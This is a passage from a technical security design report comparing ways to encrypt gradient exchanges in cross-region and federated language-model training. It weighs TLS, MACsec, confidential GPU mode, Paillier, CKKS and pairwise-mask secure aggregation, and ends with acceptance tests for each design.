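The CPUs also have to encrypt and decrypt data as fast as the link carries it. Asad and Grunseid estimate that one CPU core can process at most about 13.9 GB per second with AES-GCM. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 GB per second, so TLS would need about four cores for each direction. The encrypted path from each GPU to the CPU carries about 10 GB per second, so the eight GPUs in one server could in principle supply 80 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, so the owner would have to check this estimate on the actual machines.

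Protection costs much more inside each region, where servers exchange gradients at every step. If each GPU holds an eighth of the model, its share of the gradient is 17.5 GB. In a ring of 64 servers, it sends

2 × 63/64 × 17.5 = 34.5 GB per step.

Unencrypted RDMA could send this in 0.7 seconds. In confidential mode, where data passes through the CPU, it would take about 3.4 seconds, or nearly 7 if the same core also handles the incoming data. That is a large share of a 25-second step, although some of it could overlap with computation. The owner could reduce the delay by letting groups of servers train independently between exchanges, but would have to check that the model still learned just as well.

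### Why Design A doesn't use Paillier

With unpacked Paillier, each value becomes a 512-byte ciphertext:

70 billion × 512 bytes = 35.8 TB per exchange.

That would take 12 minutes at 400 Gb/s, which is too slow for an exchange at every step but tolerable with 500 steps between exchanges. The encryption would still be too slow. At the speed recorded in BatchCrypt's benchmark, a single machine would take about 2.8 years to encrypt one update, so each region would need some 7,200 such machines to finish before the next exchange.

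CKKS would reduce the update to about 4.6 TB and the transfer to 91 seconds. But homomorphic encryption would still serve no purpose here, because the owner's protected machines add the updates.

### Protections for each link

Three adversaries from the threat table apply to Design A: the network eavesdropper, the cloud operator and someone with a stolen administrator account.

| Link | Protection | Adversary | What stays open |
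|---|---|---|---|
| GPU to GPU in a server | Confidential mode with encrypted NVLink | Cloud operator | Physical attacks on the CPU's memory |
| Server to server in a region | TLS between confidential virtual machines | Eavesdropper and cloud operator | Traffic volume and timing |
| Region to region | The same TLS, plus the provider's MACsec | Eavesdropper and cloud operator | The time and size of each exchange |
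| Server to storage | Encrypted, signed checkpoints, with keys released only after attestation | Cloud operator and stolen account | Anyone who can change the key-release rules |
| Management network and job launcher | Short-lived certificates, narrow permissions and a second approver | Stolen account | Two administrators acting together |

TLS leaves packet headers readable, which is one reason to keep MACsec underneath it. TLS also suits the long link because RoCEv2 doesn't naturally extend over long distances, as *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) notes. *ScaleAcross* connects sites through VXLAN tunnels, which keep different customers' traffic apart but don't encrypt it, so an owner whose provider offers "isolated" networks between regions still needs TLS.

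Confidential mode adds the most overhead of these protections, and whether it is needed depends on who owns the buildings. If the owner ran both sites and trusted the staff, it could turn confidential mode off and let network cards read GPU memory directly again. This would avoid the 10 to 13% slowdown inside each server and the detour through the CPU. The owner would still need MACsec or IPsec between the regions and the same controls on administrators.

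### Design B: five organisations, one shared model

The five organisations fine-tune a public language model with LoRA, and we assume they train 20 million parameters. *FedAttr* (2026) used a similar set-up, with ten participants who each trained 24.1 million parameters of Llama-3.2-3B for five rounds. We also assume that each organisation trains on its own machines and has a 1 Gb/s connection, that an outside hosting company runs the aggregator, and that at most two organisations would conspire with that company.

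A masked update at 32 bits per value takes 20 million × 4 bytes = 80 MB. With five participants, each value can use up to 29 bits, because the sum of five 29-bit values is always less than 2³². Unpacked Paillier would need 20 million × 512 bytes = 10.2 GB.

| Method | Upload per round | Time at 1 Gb/s | Who can read the sum | Whom the organisations must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise masks | 80 MB | 0.6 s | The aggregator | Enough of the other members |
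| Unpacked Paillier, shared key | 10.2 GB | 82 s | Everyone with the key | Every key-holder, not to help the aggregator |
| CKKS, split key | About 1.3 GB, plus 0.65 GB to help decrypt | 16 s | Whoever collects the decryption terms | Enough of the other members |
| Aggregator in a TEE | 80 MB | 0.6 s | Whoever the program releases it to | The chip maker, and everyone who can open the server |

Unpacked Paillier is impractical here too, since encrypting one update would take about seven hours at BatchCrypt's speed. CKKS is practical. Jin and colleagues tested an image model with 21.8 million parameters, close to Design B's size, and combining three encrypted copies took 38 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for unencrypted ones. That delay is small for an organisation that trains for an hour between exchanges, so the choice depends mainly on trust.

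Secure aggregation with pairwise masks fits these assumptions best. The hosting company cannot read any single update, and it gains little from seeing their sum because the base model is public. Physical access to the server might let the company defeat a TEE, but it doesn't help the company read masked updates.

The organisations would set the recovery threshold at *t* = 4, so that a round can finish without one of them. A dishonest aggregator would then need eight signatures to get two conflicting lists of uploads accepted, but could collect only seven. If one honest organisation is also absent, however, the sum includes only two honest updates, each hidden only by the other. If the organisations find this too risky, they can set *t* = 5 and accept that a single failure stops the round.

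They also need a LoRA method that works with sums. *FedAttr* used two LoRA methods in its experiments, FedIT and FLoRA. FedIT averages the participants' add-on matrices, which secure aggregation can do. FLoRA joins the matrices side by side, so the server has to see each participant's matrices separately.

Even if the masks work perfectly, averaging the matrices separately can give a different result from the true average change, because each participant's change to the model is the product of two matrices. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and one participant has 1 and 4 while another has 3 and 2. Their changes are 4 and 6, which average 5. Averaging the matrices first gives 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

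TLS protects the uploads from eavesdroppers. Before uploading, each organisation checks that its hash of the model matches the others'. Each organisation then applies the sum to its own copy of the model, so the hosting company can't replace the finished model. The masks don't stop a member from sending a poisoned update, so the organisations would have to rely on contracts and on testing the model with their own data. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, argue that hospitals can reasonably trust one another to this extent, because they know each other and can sign agreements before training starts.

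### Which change in trust would alter the choice

If the base model were secret, the organisations would need homomorphic encryption to hide the sums from the hosting company. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues note that federated learning only requires the aggregator to coordinate the work, not to learn the result. A key that all the organisations share would be unsafe, since Design B assumes that up to two of them may conspire with the company.

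A split key avoids this, but attacks published in recent years force participants in such schemes to add very large noise when they decrypt together, which can easily double the data they send. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues propose a scheme in which each participant encrypts under its own secret key and the protocol cancels the encryption errors during decryption, so the large noise is unnecessary. The scheme can only compute averages, every participant has to help decrypt, and the security proof assumes that all of them follow the protocol. It is also new, so Design B's organisations would be wise to wait for other researchers to examine it.

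If the members worried more about harmful updates from one another than about the hosting company, an aggregator in a TEE would be the better choice. Its program could read individual updates, compare them and take a median, and the members could use attestation to check which program was running. If they trusted the company with every update, TLS alone would be enough.

### Acceptance tests

The owner or the organisations should run six tests with invented data before training starts, and repeat them after any change to drivers, network settings or keys.

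| Test | Failure in Design A | Failure in Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the updates with a known value, capture packets and look for plaintext | The value, or a repeating 16-byte block, appears on any link | The same, or the aggregator can read a single update once it has removed TLS |
| Present an expired identity | The server joins the job or receives a key | The aggregator accepts the upload, or other members agree masks with the expired key |
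| Alter a message in transit | The receiver adds the altered values to its total | The same, or the aggregator returns a false sum and nobody notices |
| Remove a participant mid-round | The other region hangs, or the missing one gets the model on its return without new attestation | The round hangs, the sum looks like random numbers, or a late upload becomes readable |
| Compare the protected sum with a plain one | Any bit of the sum between regions differs | The error is larger than rounding explains, or large values come out badly wrong |
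| Rotate keys under load | Lost frames stall the exchange, plaintext appears, or a packet number repeats under one key | Some pairs use old keys and others new ones, so their masks don't cancel |

Design B as described fails part of the alteration test because nothing in it detects a false sum. Its members can add verification tags or record the gap as a risk they accept.

Each test needs a control to show that it can fail. The tester should switch encryption off and confirm that the capture finds the known value, and should present a valid identity and confirm that the system accepts it. Otherwise, the tests could pass only because the capture was on the wrong port or the system refused everyone.

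Capturing packets at only one point may miss most of the traffic. Inam and colleagues give the example of a 4 GB gradient that NCCL splits into four 1 GB chunks. Each chunk travels as a separate flow, possibly by a different route. The tester has to capture packets on every route or check that the captured bytes add up to the expected 140 GB.

In Design B, the tester should also submit the same values in two rounds. If the two masked uploads are identical, the software is reusing its masks. The aggregator could then subtract one real upload from the next and see exactly how an organisation's update had changed.

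Tests of expired identities should include setting the verifier's clock back, because a machine whose clock is behind may accept an expired certificate. They should also cover a connection that is already open when its certificate expires.

**Altered messages.** RDMA packets carry an ordinary checksum that anyone can recalculate. The tester must correct it after changing the data. Otherwise the network card will discard the packet even without encryption, and an unprotected link will seem to pass. Sending a recorded packet a second time should also have no effect. Bångsbo and colleagues left altered and replayed packets out of their threat model, so their switch-based design could encrypt a gradient and still fail this test.

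**Missing participants.** Decoupled DiLoCo waits only for a minimum number of learners. With a minimum of one, either region in Design A could continue alone. In the developers' simulation of 150,000 chips, a system with two learners never stopped completely, while one with a single learner ran 88% of the time. In Design B, however, a minimum of one would reveal an organisation's update. The tester should therefore remove a second organisation and confirm that the round stops instead of releasing the sum of three updates.

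Encryption doesn't change values, so the total of the two regions' updates in Design A should match the unencrypted total exactly. Design B rounds its values, so its sum can differ slightly from the true one. With 29 bits covering the range from −1 to 1, the sum of five values should be within about 0.00000001 of the true sum.

The test data must include the largest permitted values. If someone mistakenly set the software to 30 bits per value, ordinary gradients near zero would still add up correctly, but five values of 1 would exceed 2³² and wrap around, and the aggregator would report −3 instead of 5. If the organisations used CKKS, they would also need to check its precision setting. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the two lowest settings changed a model's accuracy by up to 1.85 points, while higher ones had no effect.

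**Key rotation.** An exchange in Design A lasts 2.8 seconds and happens every three and a half hours, so a key change at a random moment would have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of coinciding with one. The tester should therefore run exchanges continuously and trigger the change by hand. IP Infusion's *MACsec* claims that the company's software loses no packets during a change, because receivers accept both the old and new keys for a while. The tester should confirm this and check that receivers eventually reject the old key.

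Standard MACsec gives each frame a 32-bit number, and Seaman's *The XPN recovery algorithm* calls it an absolute requirement that no number repeat under one key. Design A sends about 16 million frames per exchange, so it would use up the numbers in about 39 days. At full speed, they would run out in 13 minutes with 9,000-byte frames, or in 9.5 seconds with the smallest frames in Juniper's test, at 454 million a second. Seaman's 2011 proposal for longer numbers, *GCM Cipher Suites with Extended Packet Numbering*, put the shortest time at just over 2 seconds, which doesn't fit Juniper's frame rate.

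He also warned that a software upgrade can suspend key changes for about 60 seconds, so the tester should try changing keys during an upgrade. Juniper's *MACSec* requires the longer, 64-bit packet numbers on all links of 40 Gb/s or more. These prevent repeated packet numbers, but AES-GCM's limit on packets per key still applies. If Design A changed its key at every exchange, each key would protect about 16 million frames, well below 2²⁷ (134 million), the lower of Hoefler and colleagues' limits.
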